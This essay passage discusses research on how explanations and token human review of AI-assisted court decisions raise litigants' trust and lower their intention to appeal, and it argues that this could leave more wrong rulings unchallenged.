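Litigants also see explanations, which can affect whether they appeal. In a study by researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin, 859 UK adults imagined losing a case in which the court had used AI. Some were told how the AI worked, others were told how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest got no explanation. *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*, a November 2026 press release from ResponseSource, reports the results on seven-point scales.

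| | No explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional trust in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached its recommendation) |

The explanations increased trust mainly by making people feel respected, which accounted for 61% to 72% of the effect. Respect is a good reason to explain a decision, but a court could show the same respect when explaining a wrong decision.

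If explanations discourage appeals against right and wrong rulings equally, the court's appeal statistics will improve even though more wrong rulings go unchallenged. Suppose 1,000 people lose their cases, 100 of them wrongly, and 30% of each group would appeal. If explanations lower that to 24%, the court has 60 fewer appeals to hear, 54 against correct rulings and six against wrong ones. The study measured intentions in an imagined case, so it can't show how large the real effect would be.

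Human review can be just as reassuring. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments on sentencing, bail and arbitration, with 7,651 participants. People rated an algorithm's decisions as less fair than a human's. The gap disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the review was minimal. It closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing," in which token review can make a flawed process look legitimate.

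A court could test for this danger by giving people explanations of both correct and incorrect rulings. A useful explanation would reduce appeals against the correct rulings more than appeals against the incorrect ones. Explanations that state specific facts are probably more useful. A debtor who reads only that AI compared the court papers with seven legal requirements has nothing to dispute, but one who reads "last payment: December 4, 2022" may remember that the payments stopped in 2019.
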